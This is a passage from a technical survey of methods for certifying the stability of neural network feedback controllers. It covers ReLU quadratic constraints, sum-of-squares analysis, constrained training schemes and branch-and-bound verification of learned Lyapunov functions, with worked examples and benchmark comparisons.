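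Using the full set takes a lot of computation, since ten neurons have 1,024 patterns and twenty have more than a million. Checking even one matrix for copositivity is hard in general (co-NP-complete), so Vahedi Noori and colleagues replace the requirement with a stricter one that fits in a semidefinite program. The matrix must be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix without negative entries. For up to four neurons, the two requirements are equivalent.

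In a test on a four-state loop with four ReLUs, whose effect was scaled by a factor α, constraints already known in the literature proved stability up to α = 0.699, and the complete set of constraints proved it up to about 1.10. Computing twenty points on a performance curve took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the earlier constraints.

They also bounded the ratio of output change to input change for a network with three ReLUs. The standard constraints gave a bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 seconds, and the complete set of constraints for differences between inputs gave 1.1817 in 3.6 seconds. The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is exact to the digits given. Both examples are very small, and a network of practical size would require using only a subset of the constraints.

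ReLU constraints can also link time steps. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) considers a single ReLU with input v and output w. For any two time steps j and k, the products w(j)w(k), (w(j) − v(j))(w(k) − v(k)) and w(j)(w(k) − v(k)) are non-negative. Weighted sums of these products form a family of IQCs that contains the whole Zames–Falb family. The test again scales the nonlinearity's effect by α, and the table lists the largest α for which each method proved stability.

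| Past steps in the filter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb constraints | 0.6500 | 0.9094 | 0.9109 | 0.9109 |
| ReLU constraints | 0.6504 | 1.4553 | 169.68 | 221.19 |

The jump occurs because the loop with a ReLU is stable for every α ≥ 0. The loop obeys v(k+1) = 0.5v(k) − α(2w(k) + 0.92w(k−1)). Since w is never negative, the next v is at most half the current one. Once v is negative, it stays negative, so the neuron stays off and v halves at every step.

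The Zames–Falb constraints also have to cover the function w = v, for which the loop is unstable above α ≈ 1.09, so they cannot certify stability beyond that value, however long the filter is. In this example, the slope constraints fail to certify an unlimited range of stable loops, and even 221 is an underestimate.

*Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* extends these constraints to several neurons. It tests them on a loop with two ReLUs by bounding the largest possible ratio of the output's size to the disturbance's size. Without past steps, the bound is 14.22 with slope constraints and 4.017 with ReLU constraints. With three past steps, the bounds are 1.698 and 1.136, and the solver takes 0.76 and 1.34 seconds. Including more past steps can never make the bound worse, but each step adds two states per neuron, one for the input and one for the output, so 20 neurons and three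 past steps add 120 states.

### Beyond quadratic inequalities

A pair of straight lines fits tanh poorly, because the curve is steep near zero and flat further out. Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, replace the lines with polynomial curves. One of their constraints for w = tanh(v) is

(v − w³ − w)(w³/6 + w − v) ≥ 0

For positive v up to about 1.79, the cubic constraint places v between w + w³/6 and w + w³, where w = tanh(v) is the output. At v = 1, where the true output is 0.762, it allows outputs from 0.68 to 0.88, while the local sector for the same interval allows 0.53 to 1.

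With polynomial constraints, the decrease condition is a polynomial inequality instead of a quadratic one. A sum-of-squares program checks it by searching for a way to write the polynomial as a sum of squared polynomials, which can't be negative. This search is also a semidefinite program. But because the unknown V multiplies another unknown polynomial, the method alternates between enlarging the region with V fixed and reshaping V.

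Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on two continuous-time systems without a neural network. The first has three states and an LQR controller whose output passes through tanh, so it resembles a network with one neuron. The polynomial constraints certified 3.38 times the volume that a sector constraint did, or about 50% more in each of the three dimensions. The computation took 309 seconds instead of 265. Both runs used a quadratic V, so the gain came from describing tanh better.

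The second system has two states and an exponential term. Its certified area was 5.16 times larger after 15 rounds and reportedly 16 times larger after 100 rounds, although the listed areas, 1.16 and 25.6, have a ratio of 22. The sector result took 67 seconds and the 100 rounds took 1,593 seconds. The program's size grows combinatorially with the number of states and the degree of the polynomials. Each neuron in a network would add at least one more variable, so these gains may not carry over to networks with dozens of neurons.

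Detailleur and colleagues also use sum-of-squares programs, but they describe the network exactly instead of approximating it, using polynomial equations and inequalities that form a semialgebraic set. This works directly for ReLU. Tanh doesn't satisfy any polynomial equation, so they propose replacing it with w = cv/√(1 + c²v²), where c = 1.171, which has the same S shape and limits of ±1. With the helper variable s = √(v² + 1/c²), the replacement satisfies ws = v and s² = v² + 1/c² exactly. The engineer has to build the network with this function from the start, because a certificate for the replacement doesn't apply to a tanh network.

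Detailleur and colleagues' Lyapunov function V can also depend on the neurons' outputs. For a ReLU network, V then has a different formula in each region where the same neurons are active, so the certified region no longer has to be an ellipsoid. A decreasing V does not by itself prove stability, though. For the unstable system x⁺ = 2x, the function V = (x − 2)²(x + 2)²/5 falls at every step that starts within 0.5 of zero, but only because V has a peak at the equilibrium. Detailleur and colleagues exclude such functions either by restricting the form of V or by proving in the same optimization problem that the state never leaves the region.

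In one test, they trained a ReLU network with two layers of five neurons to imitate an MPC controller for the two-state plant whose input stays between −1 and 1. They used 62,500 samples from the MPC controller, which plans ten steps ahead, and then adjusted the network's output layer so that the origin was an equilibrium. Two more ReLUs limit the output. The algorithm started from a small ellipse, enlarged it in seven rounds and ended with a region bounded by a fourth-degree polynomial curve.

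The final certified region is smaller than the set of states from which the MPC expert can find a plan, but it includes some states outside that set. From those states, the neural-network copy provably returns to equilibrium even though the expert's planning problem has no solution. The last round stopped because of numerical tolerances, so a larger region may be certifiable.

### During training or afterwards

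The training LMI of Yin and colleagues uses only local sectors, with one multiplier per neuron. Links between neurons are hard to add because the LMI's unknown Q₂ is the inverse of the multiplier matrix Λ. If Λ is diagonal, Q₂ is also diagonal and only needs positive diagonal entries. With three or more linked neurons, the inverses of the allowed matrices no longer form a convex set, so the certificate update would no longer be a semidefinite program.

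Another obstacle to linking time steps is that the off-by-one filter mixes each neuron's input with its output. The slope constraint for the pendulum's sine does the same, and neither fits the convex training conditions. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* states that methods for learning controllers currently rely on static constraints, which don't link time steps, and suggests that these methods could incorporate dynamic ones.

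Once the weights are fixed, these obstacles disappear. The decrease inequality is then linear in the multipliers of every quadratic constraint in this section, and sum-of-squares methods can also be used. An engineer can therefore train with sectors and certify with a tighter method. The semialgebraic replacement for tanh must be chosen before training because it changes the network, but the certificate still comes afterwards.

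During training, the looser constraint restricts which controllers can be learned, and a tighter analysis afterwards can't undo that. With state limits of ±1.915, the training LMI rejects a pair of neurons with output weights −2 and 1.2, although it accepts the same function written as a single neuron with weight −0.8. Here training can satisfy the LMI by reducing the cancellation between the two weights, but this isn't always possible. For positive x, tanh flattens as x grows, so first-layer neurons that all push the state the same way give a correction that grows ever more slowly. Copying an expert whose correction grows faster further from the centre takes neurons that oppose each other, and the constraint limits how strongly they can do so.

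## What does the constraint cost as networks grow, and how else can it be enforced in training?

The networks in the imitation-learning experiments have 20 or 32 neurons. Much larger ones would be impractical to train the same way, because every round of ADMM includes a certificate update, which solves a semidefinite program for Q and L. For a plant with n states and m inputs and a network with h neurons, that program has n(n + 1)/2 unknowns in Q₁, h in Q₂ and (m + h)(n + h) in L. The table gives the count for the vehicle, which has four states and one input.

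| Neurons | Unknowns in the certificate update | Unknowns with the weights fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 534 | 30 |
| 200 | 41,214 | 210 |
| 2,000 | 4,012,014 | 2,010 |

Yin and colleagues note that the solver's work grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. At that rate, going from 20 to 200 neurons multiplies the work by about 460,000, and going from 200 to 2,000 multiplies it by another 920,000. At each iteration, a standard solver solves a system of linear equations with one equation per unknown. On a computer that does a trillion operations a second, solving one such system takes 0.05 milliseconds for 20 neurons, 23 seconds for 200 and eight months for 2,000. Storing the matrix for 2,000 neurons would take 129 terabytes.

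Some of these unknowns are unnecessary. Because Q₂ is diagonal, the block L₄ = Ñ_vz Q₂ is zero wherever Ñ_vz is, which is three quarters of its entries in a network with two equal layers. Fixing those entries at zero would cut the unknowns from 41,214 to 11,214 and make the solve about fifty times faster. The growth rate would stay the same, because the number of weights between the two layers still grows with the square of the number of neurons.

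Analysing a finished network takes less computation than adjusting one to satisfy the constraint, because the unknowns, P and one multiplier per neuron, grow only in proportion to the neurons. In their work on dissipativity, Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that checking a fixed controller takes on the order of (n² + h)²(n + h)² operations, while adjusting one takes (n + h)⁶. Doubling the neurons of a large network therefore multiplies the work of checking by 16 and of adjusting by 64. If the constants are similar, certifying a network of 2,000 neurons takes about as much work as one constrained update to a network of 160. The off-by-one IQC removes much of this advantage because it adds a state per neuron. For the vehicle with 2,000 neurons, P alone would have two million unknowns.

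### Projecting after every learning step

ADMM lets the weights violate the constraint during training and gradually reduces the violation. The alternative is to correct the weights after each learning step, as Havens and Hu did for linear gains. *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems* (Gu, Yin and colleagues, 2021) does this for neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

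Their plants are partly observed, which means that the controller receives some measurements y = Cx instead of the whole state. A cart on a frictionless track whose controller sees only its position is an example. Any force that depends on the position alone acts like a spring, so the cart oscillates forever. To damp the motion, the controller has to work out the velocity from how the position changes, and for that it needs memory. Gu and colleagues use a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state ξ from one step to the next:

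ξ⁺ = A_K ξ + B₁w + B₂y

u = C₁ξ + D₁w + D₂y

v = C₂ξ + D₃y, with w = φ(v)

The loop transformation again gives a closed-loop matrix T and the condition

[diag(P, Λ), Tᵀ; T, diag(P⁻¹, Λ⁻¹)] ⪰ 0

Yin and colleagues make this linear by multiplying T by Q, which mixes the weights with the certificate and leads to the equality f(N)Q = L. Gu and colleagues leave T unchanged and take Q₁ = P⁻¹ and Q₂ = Λ⁻¹ as unknowns. They replace P in the top-left block with 2P̄ − P̄Q₁P̄, where P̄ is the value of P from the previous step, and replace Λ in the same way.

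With a single state, P is 1/q and its replacement is 2p̄ − p̄²q, the tangent to the curve 1/q at q = 1/p̄. The curve never drops below its tangents, so any weights that satisfy the condition with the replacement also satisfy the original. The new condition is linear in Q₁, Q₂ and the weights together, but somewhat stricter. For the one-state plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −k tanh(x) and the sector [0.5, 1], the original condition requires k above 0.4. If the previous certificate was P̄ = 1 and Λ̄ = 0.2, which certifies k = 0.8, the new condition requires k above about 0.42.

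Each round takes one gradient step on the weights, then solves a semidefinite program for the nearest weights and matrices that satisfy the condition. The new matrices supply the tangents for the next round. Those tangents touch the curve at the current solution, so the current weights satisfy the next round's condition and the program always has a solution.

The solution contains the network's weights, so training leaves no residual beyond the solver's tolerance. This is possible because Gu and colleagues use one layer of neurons per time step and fix the sector bounds in advance, which makes the loop transformation a one-to-one change of variables. In the layered networks of Yin and colleagues, by contrast, the weights of successive layers multiply each other, and the sector bounds change with the weights.

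Gu and colleagues tested the method on six tasks: balancing a pendulum with a linear model, balancing it with a nonlinear model, balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a two-link arm, steering a vehicle, and regulating a power grid with ten generators. The controllers had 16 neurons and 16 hidden states, or 20 of each for the grid. Even for the pendulum, the program has 1,020 unknowns. Training ran for up to 1,000 rounds, compared with 16 to 20 for ADMM, but still finished within tens of minutes on a 36-core machine.

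With projection, the trajectories converged in every task. With plain policy gradient, trajectories from some starting states diverged in every task except vehicle steering, the only plant that Gu and colleagues class as stable without control. But the projection used a model of the plant, which policy gradient did not have. On the cart, the vehicle and the grid, the projected controller reached its best reward after a single step, which suggests that the model mattered more than the learning. Gu and colleagues did not compare the projected controller with a linear controller designed from the same model.

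The theorem guarantees convergence from every starting state, but for the nonlinear pendulum, the sector bound on θ − sin θ holds only up to a tilt of 1.4 radians (80 degrees). The proof therefore covers only starting states from which the tilt provably stays below that limit, and Gu and colleagues don't compute the size of this region.

### Certified networks against certified linear controllers

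Junnarkar and colleagues made the comparison with linear controllers. Their controller is a recurrent implicit neural network, which has memory, like the one above, and whose neurons can feed one another within the same instant, as in the networks of Calafiore and El Ghaoui. Ordinary layered networks are a special case in which most of the weights between neurons are zero, and the training algorithm can hold them at zero.

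The constraint is dissipativity, a generalisation of Lyapunov stability to systems with a disturbance d and an output e. A storage function plays the part of V. Between any two times, it may rise by no more than the total of a chosen supply rate s(d, e). A supply rate of zero gives stability. The choice γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖² limits the size of the output to γ times that of the disturbance, apart from the effect of the starting state. Training repeats four steps:

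1. Take a reinforcement-learning step on the weights θ, which gives θ′.
2. Solve the analysis problem for θ′. If some P and Λ certify it, keep θ′ and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, use the latest P and Λ to convert θ′ into variables in which the constraint is an LMI, and find the nearest solution.
4. Take P and Λ from that solution, hold them fixed, and find the weights nearest to θ′ that they certify.

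Step 3 solves its program twice. The second time, it allows a solution slightly further away, such as by 5% or 10%, to get matrices that are safer to invert. Step 4 is included because a small change in the converted variables can cause a large change in the weights. Junnarkar and colleagues found that when they trained directly on the converted variables, results varied more between runs and reward sometimes dropped suddenly.

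The computation in steps 3 and 4 grows with the sixth power of the number of plant states plus neurons. With 16 neurons, going from 2 plant states to 100 multiplies the computation by about 70,000.

In their pendulum experiment, the controller saw only the angle, and the reward penalised only the squared torque. If the pendulum fell too far, the episode ended with no further penalty, so a controller that applied no torque got the best score. The two unconstrained networks learned to output zero, and the pendulum fell. The networks trained under the constraint stabilised it. Their total penalty was a tenth of that of a linear controller trained with the same algorithm and the same guarantee, although the pendulum took longer to settle. The episodes lasted only two seconds, so part of the reduction may be torque that the networks would have applied after the end.

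The table shows the certified network's cost, averaged over three training runs, for different network sizes and numbers of learning steps between projections. The largest possible cost is 1.

| Setting | Mean cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 16 neurons | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 32 neurons | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Projection every step | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Projection every 5 steps | 0.05 | 0.04 |
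| Projection every 20 steps | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The rows for 16 neurons and for projection at every step describe the same configuration, yet their means are 0.05 and 0.02. Differences of 0.03 are therefore within the noise, and projecting every five steps may be no worse than projecting at every step. The increases to 0.23 and 0.27 are much larger. A network with 32 neurons can compute everything that one with 16 can, so its higher mean comes from training, which Junnarkar and colleagues describe as unstable at that size. A larger program takes longer to solve and can also come with worse controllers. When projections are rare, the weights drift further from the certified set between them, and each projection undoes more of what the network has learned. The controller is certified only after a projection or a successful check, so training has to end with one.

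The second experiment tests the guarantee against model error. A cart carries a flexible metal rod one metre long with a weight on top, and the controller receives only the position of the tip. Training uses the flexible model, while the constraint uses a rigid-rod model with an uncertainty block of gain 0.1, large enough to cover the difference between the rigid and flexible models. The constraint also limits the gain from a force disturbance to the rigid model's state to at most 0.99.

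The reward favoured small states and small forces. The unconstrained networks scored highest but didn't stabilise the cart, because most of the reward came from keeping the force small. The certified network scored close to the unconstrained network of the same type and well above the certified linear controller. In the plotted simulation, it brought the cart to rest about as quickly as the linear controller, with less force. The certificates are for controllers that act continuously, and Junnarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold exactly in their simulations, which update the controller at fixed intervals.

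### Training for a stability margin

Aviation regulators often express robustness as stability margins. The gain margin is the range of factors by which the controller's effect can change before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the amount of delay-like phase shift the loop tolerates. A loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable when gain and phase both change slightly at once. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) therefore trains controllers for a disk margin, which covers simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

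The disk margin allows the input to be multiplied by any complex factor

(1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), with |δ| < α

where α sets the size of the disk and σ skews it towards larger or smaller gains. With σ = 0, the gain can vary between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and the reciprocal of that number. For the one-state plant, the controller u = −0.5x has a disk margin of α = 0.857, which means that its gain can be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.5 times its nominal value. For u = −0.25x the margin is 0.222, and the range is only 0.8 to 1.25. If training required a linear copy to have a margin of 0.857, its gain would have to lie between −0.88 and −0.5, so it couldn't copy the second controller.

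To use the margin in an LMI, Junnarkar and colleagues replace the number δ with an uncertainty block whose gain is below α. The block can be nonlinear and vary over time, so the guarantee covers more than the classical margin does. They then train with the same alternation of learning steps, checks and projections. Each successful check updates the multiplier for the uncertainty, which stays fixed during projections. Bisection with the same check can also find the largest certifiable α for a finished network.

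### Penalties and barriers

Training can avoid semidefinite programs by penalising violations of the constraint. Junnarkar and colleagues add λ · max(0, largest eigenvalue of E) to the loss, where E is the matrix that must have no positive eigenvalue, and train the weights, P and the multipliers together by gradient descent. Computing the eigenvalue takes work proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, compared with the sixth power for a semidefinite program.

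But the rest of the loss can outweigh a penalty. For example, the one-state plant with the linear controller u = −kx needs k above 0.2 for stability. Suppose the loss is k², a measure of control effort, and the penalty is λ(0.2 − k) when k is below 0.2. For any λ under 0.4, the minimum is at k = λ/2, so the loop is unstable. For larger λ, the minimum is at k = 0.2, the edge of stability. The right λ depends on the task, so one has to search for it.

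In the pendulum experiment, λ = 0.1 was the smallest of four weights for which the final controller passed the check, and its cost was comparable to that of projection early in training and steadier later on. On the flexible rod, the smallest weight that passed in all three runs was 1, but the controller barely moved from its linear starting point and its reward was only about a quarter of that with projection. Smaller weights gave a higher reward, but the check failed. The penalty does not guarantee stability, but if the finished network passes the analysis, its certificate is as good as any other.

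Barrier methods keep the weights inside the feasible set throughout training. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (Pauli, Funcke and colleagues, 2022) adds −ρ log det M to the loss, where the matrix M must stay positive definite and ρ is a small positive number. As M approaches the boundary of the feasible set, its determinant goes to zero and the added term to infinity, which keeps gradient steps from reaching the boundary. For example, if a linear imitation controller u = −kx has the loss (k − 0.19)² and the barrier is −ρ log(1 − (1.2 − k)²), the minimum is at k ≈ 0.218 for ρ = 0.001 and at k ≈ 0.2005 for ρ = 0.00001. Both controllers are stable, and the larger ρ leaves more margin.

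The gradient of log det M is M⁻¹. To compute it, Pauli and colleagues factor M into a triangular matrix and its transpose. This is possible exactly when M is positive definite, so they also use the factorisation to check whether a step has stayed feasible. A step that is too large can cross the boundary of the feasible set, so they choose small steps and shrink them as training continues. For the vehicle with 2,000 neurons, factoring the 2,004-row matrix of the decrease inequality would take about three milliseconds on the computer that performs a trillion operations per second.

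They tested the method by using it to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. The table gives training times for a classifier with two layers of ten neurons, relative to unconstrained training.

| Method | Relative training time | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 0.868 |
| Barrier | 1.15 to 1.30 | 0.903 to 0.904 |
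| Projection after every step | 7.35 | 0.902 |
| ADMM | 78.72 | 0.851 |

Training a classifier of handwritten digits with layers of 100 and 30 neurons took 1.74 times as long with the barrier method as without constraints, and 104 times as long with ADMM. The barrier network was also more accurate (98.2% against 88.3%), but it was less strictly constrained, with a Lipschitz constant of 16.7 against 7.8 for the ADMM network.

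Part of the speed comes from the layered structure of the Lipschitz constraint. Its matrix couples each layer only to its neighbours, so Pauli and colleagues can factor it block by block. The decrease inequality for a control loop has nearly the same pattern, but feedback also couples the last layer to the plant's state. With only two layers, this coupling leaves no zero blocks in the matrix.

Pauli and colleagues note that a barrier also works for constraints that aren't linear in the unknowns, whereas ADMM needs an LMI. For a control loop, one could apply the barrier directly to the decrease inequality, without the loop transformation or the equality f(N)Q = L. The weights would then satisfy the inequality after every accepted step. Training would have to start from a feasible point and recompute the sector bounds as the weights changed. Small weights give a feasible start for a Lipschitz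 limit, but a network with small weights can't keep a pendulum upright. One could instead begin with a network that behaves almost like a stabilising linear gain and solve the analysis LMI once for P and the multipliers. Pauli and colleagues didn't test closed loops, so it is unknown whether the speed carries over to them.

### A projection inside the network

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) builds the constraint into a network's last layer. The network takes in the matrices of a linear plant with a bounded disturbance and outputs a linear gain, which is the controller, and an ellipsoid that the state can't leave. It replaces a solver when controllers are needed for many similar plants.

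The last layer moves the network's raw output y to a point where F(y) ⪰ 0, where F is a matrix that depends linearly on y. Projecting onto this set in one step is hard, so the layer introduces a matrix X and alternates between enforcing two easier conditions, X = F(y) and X ⪰ 0. Enforcing X = F(y) takes one linear solve, while enforcing X ⪰ 0 takes an eigenvalue decomposition and setting the negative eigenvalues to zero. This alternation, called Douglas–Rachford splitting, converges to a point that satisfies both conditions. Training can differentiate through the limit without storing the iterations.

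Tang and colleagues compared the layer with a numerical solver and with a network trained on a penalty alone. The plants had two states and one input. The unfamiliar ones were more unstable than those in the training data.

| Method | LMI violated, training plants | LMI violated, unfamiliar plants | Unstable loop, unfamiliar plants | Milliseconds per unfamiliar plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 46.6% | 79.2% | 56.7% | 0.006 |
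| 500 iterations | 3.2% | 14.6% | 0.6% | 0.33 |
| 1,000 iterations | 1.2% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.66 |
| 4,000 iterations | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 2.63 |
| Solver | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.07 |

The penalty often fails on unfamiliar plants, which suggests that any certificate a network outputs without a check may be unreliable. The layer fails far less often, but it satisfies the constraint exactly only as the number of iterations goes to infinity. With 4,000 iterations, it takes half as long as the solver and violates the constraint on 3.4% of the unfamiliar plants. Any positive eigenvalue counts as a violation, however small, so many of those gains stabilise the plant anyway. Checking an output requires only the eigenvalues of a small matrix, so one could pass the failures to the solver, which would raise the average time to about 2.8 milliseconds. In a simpler task, finding ellipsoids for plants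 that are stable without control, 4,000 iterations removed every violation, including on two sets of unfamiliar plants.

The method gives up exact feasibility to solve repeated small problems faster. Tang and colleagues don't show that a projection layer could handle the 41,214 unknowns of a neural controller with 200 neurons, and they leave larger problems to future work.

### Controllers that are stable by construction

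The remaining approach is to parameterize the controller so that it is stable for every parameter value, then train it by ordinary gradient descent. For example, to keep a number a between −1 and 1, one can set a = tanh(t) and let t be any real number. Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester do the equivalent for recurrent implicit networks. In their recurrent equilibrium networks, the free parameter is a matrix X. The matrix that must be positive definite is computed as XᵀX plus a small positive multiple of the identity, so it is positive definite for any X. A formula then converts it into the network's weights, so training needs no semidefinite program.

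This makes the network stable on its own, but a stable network can still destabilise a plant. The Youla parameterisation, a classical result about linear control, closes this gap. It starts from a base controller that already stabilises the plant. Take u = −0.5x + v for the one-state plant, where v is a correction from the network. Alongside the plant, the controller runs a model of the loop, x̂⁺ = 0.7x̂ + v, and passes only the difference e = x − x̂ to the network. Then

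e⁺ = 1.2x − 0.5x + v − 0.7x̂ − v = 0.7e

The correction cancels out, so e decays to zero whatever the network does. When the input to a stable network decays to zero, its output does too, and then so does the state, which means that every stable network gives a stable loop.

For linear networks the converse also holds, so the method doesn't exclude any stabilising controller. The expert u = −0.25x corresponds to the correction v = 0.25x. Since x = e + x̂, one can compute v from e with the recursion x̂⁺ = 0.95x̂ + 0.25e, which is stable. For the unstable copy u = −0.19x, the same calculation gives x̂⁺ = 1.01x̂ + 0.31e, which is unstable, so the parameterisation can't produce the copy.

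The cancellation requires an accurate model. If the plant's coefficient is really 1.3, then e⁺ = 0.7e + 0.1x, and the correction affects its own input again. The small-gain theorem still proves stability if the network's gain is below 0.6, but using a stable network is no longer enough to guarantee it. The method also requires a base controller, and the learned controller has memory even if the expert had none. Junnarkar and colleagues note that some controllers of this type apply only to linear plants, and that a version for nonlinear plants assumes a stabilising base controller.

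*Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the plant instead of a base controller. It trains networks to represent a storage function V(x) and a supply rate xᵀQx + 2xᵀSu + uᵀRu, whose matrices Q, S and R can depend on the state. The control law is then u = −R⁻¹Sᵀx. If V rises no faster than the supply rate for every state and input, and the matrices R and SR⁻¹Sᵀ − Q are positive definite, V falls under this law and the loop is stable. The law is also optimal for a cost function that one can shape during training.

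This works for nonlinear plants and needs no semidefinite program. But the formula guarantees stability only if the learned functions satisfy these conditions at every state in the region, and gradient descent doesn't ensure that. Wang and colleagues therefore use a solver to search for states where a condition fails. They add those states to the training data and repeat the process until the solver finds none.

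## How do other ways of certifying learned controllers compare?

The semidefinite certificate replaces each neuron with a quadratic constraint, so the computation it needs grows mainly with the number of neurons. Other methods use the actual functions and check a stability condition on many small pieces of the state space, so their computation depends mainly on the number of state variables. Two further approaches also imitate an expert, but each lacks either a neural network or a proof of stability.

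### Checking a learned Lyapunov function box by box

A Lyapunov function doesn't have to be quadratic. It can be a neural network that takes in the state and outputs V, and one can train it together with the controller. Branch and bound can then prove that V decreases:

1. Train the controller and V together until a search finds no state in the region where V fails to fall.
2. Cover the region with boxes and compute a guaranteed upper bound on the change in V over each box. If the bound is negative, V falls at every state in the box.
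3. Split each box that fails into smaller boxes and bound those. The proof is complete when every box passes.

To compute a bound, the verifier encloses each nonlinear function between two straight lines that are valid on the box and carries these bounds through the whole calculation. The lines get closer to the function as the box shrinks, whereas a sector stays the same over the whole region. Loose bounds therefore increase computing time instead of reducing the certified region.

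For the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with u = −0.8 tanh(x) and V = x², a box passes if the largest possible next state is smaller than the smallest state in the box. Simple interval arithmetic is enough to check this. On the box from 1 to 2, the next state is at most 1.2 · 2 − 0.8 tanh(1) = 1.79, which is more than 1, so the box fails. Both halves also fail, but all four quarters pass. In the last quarter, for example, a state between 1.75 and 2 moves to at most 1.65.

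A box that touches zero never passes this test, because its smallest state is zero, and splitting it always leaves another box that touches zero. Verifiers therefore often leave out a small set around the equilibrium, which an LMI can cover. In this example, the sector certificate already proves that x² decreases for |x| ≤ 1.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use this approach for known nonlinear plants in discrete time. They search for violations by gradient ascent on the state, which takes little compute, and run the full verification only after training. Their controllers have 16 to 32 neurons. Their formula for V makes it positive away from the equilibrium for any weights.

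Yang and colleagues also enlarge the certified region by changing the condition on V. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in a chosen box, then kept the largest level set of V that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues require V to fall, and the next state to stay in the box, only where V is below a threshold ρ. For the two-state loop x⁺ = 0.9x with V = x₁² + x₂² and the box from −1 to 1 in each state, the earlier condition certifies a disc of area 3.14 and the new one the whole square, of area 4.

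Yang and colleagues used this method to become the first to certify neural controllers that receive only measurements instead of the full state. One controller steers a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and measures its surroundings with a lidar sensor. A second network estimates the state, so the proof has to cover four states and four estimation errors. Verification took 8.9 hours, compared with 33 seconds for a pendulum with two states. They identify the number of states as the main obstacle to extending the method.

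### Training on the bounds themselves

A network can pass every test at individual states and still have loose bounds, which force the verifier to split the region into many boxes. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds. Their training data are boxes that cover the region, and the loss penalises every box whose bound is positive. After each pass through the data, the algorithm halves the boxes that still fail, along whichever dimension lowers the loss most. The verifier then starts from these boxes instead of one large one.

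The table compares the two methods on the planar quadrotor.

| States | Method | Certified volume | Training | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yang and colleagues | 3.29 | 8.1 minutes | 1.1 hours |
| 6 | Shi and colleagues | 54.39 | 1.5 hours | 49 seconds |
| 8 | Yang and colleagues | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.5 minutes | 8.9 hours |
| 8 | Shi and colleagues | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 hours | 0.8 hours |

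Counting training, the new method was slower on the six-state system, at 1.51 hours against 1.24, but more than three times faster on the eight-state one. The region's volume grew by a factor of 16 in six dimensions and 164 in eight, making it on average 1.6 and 1.9 times as wide. The boxes also differ. For the six-state quadrotor, Yang and colleagues list a tilt limit of ±90 degrees, while Shi and colleagues list ±180.

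Proofs are harder for systems with more states because the verifier must examine many more boxes. It finished the proof after 12 boxes for the pendulum with a strong motor, 154 million for the six-state quadrotor and 2.7 billion for the eight-state one. Without the boxes from training, the eight-state proof had not finished after 12 hours. Both quadrotor controllers have only 16 neurons, so the high counts are due to the number of states.

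### Estimating the true region during training

Both methods fix the outer box in advance, which limits the region they can certify. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, let the box grow. They use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov that describes the region of attraction exactly, as the set where a certain function W is below 1. For the system ẋ = −x + x³, where ẋ is the rate of change of x, W can be x². The rate of change of W is −2x²(1 − x²), which has the form Zubov's equation requires, a negative function times (1 − W). So the region of attraction is exactly |x| < 1.

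In the first stage, Li and colleagues train V to behave like W. Half of the training states come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from near its edge, where V is close to 1. The algorithm simulates trajectories and widens the training box to include every state that a converging trajectory passes through. The second stage searches for states that violate the decrease condition and trains on them. The proof leaves out a small set around the equilibrium, less than 0.1% of the region in every system they list. The proof shows that trajectories enter this set and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the equilibrium.

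How much they could prove depended on the number of states:

- **Two states:** verification took about 4 seconds, compared with 114 to 39,265 seconds for dReal, a general-purpose solver that earlier work used.
- **Four states:** verifying a cart that balances a pole took 21 hours. The certified volume was 306, compared with 0.93 for the 2024 version of the method of Shi and colleagues, whose box had a volume of only 16.
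- **Six states:** for three flying vehicles, a search for violations found none, but there is no proof of convergence. For the planar quadrotor, 58 hours of verification proved only that the state never leaves a smaller set.
- **Twelve states:** for a quadrotor in three dimensions, the search kept finding violations. More than a million simulated trajectories all converged.

The region for the planar quadrotor has about 150,000 times the volume of the one from the 2024 version of Shi and colleagues' method, which makes it about seven times as wide in each direction. Only the smaller region has a proof.

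The pendulum results depend heavily on the benchmark. Yin and colleagues analyse a pendulum whose motor is too weak to hold it near horizontal, and their certificate stops at a tilt of 0.73 radians. Shi and colleagues use a pendulum of the same mass and length, but with a fifth of the friction and a torque limit of 0.75 newton-metres, just enough to lift it from any angle. Their certified region covers about 80% of a box that extends to ±12 radians. Li and colleagues report a certified area of 1,169, compared with 458, after enlarging their box to ±27.6 radians, more than four full turns in each direction. Angles a full turn apart are the same physical position, so much of the extra area counts the same positions again.

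### Contraction and intervals

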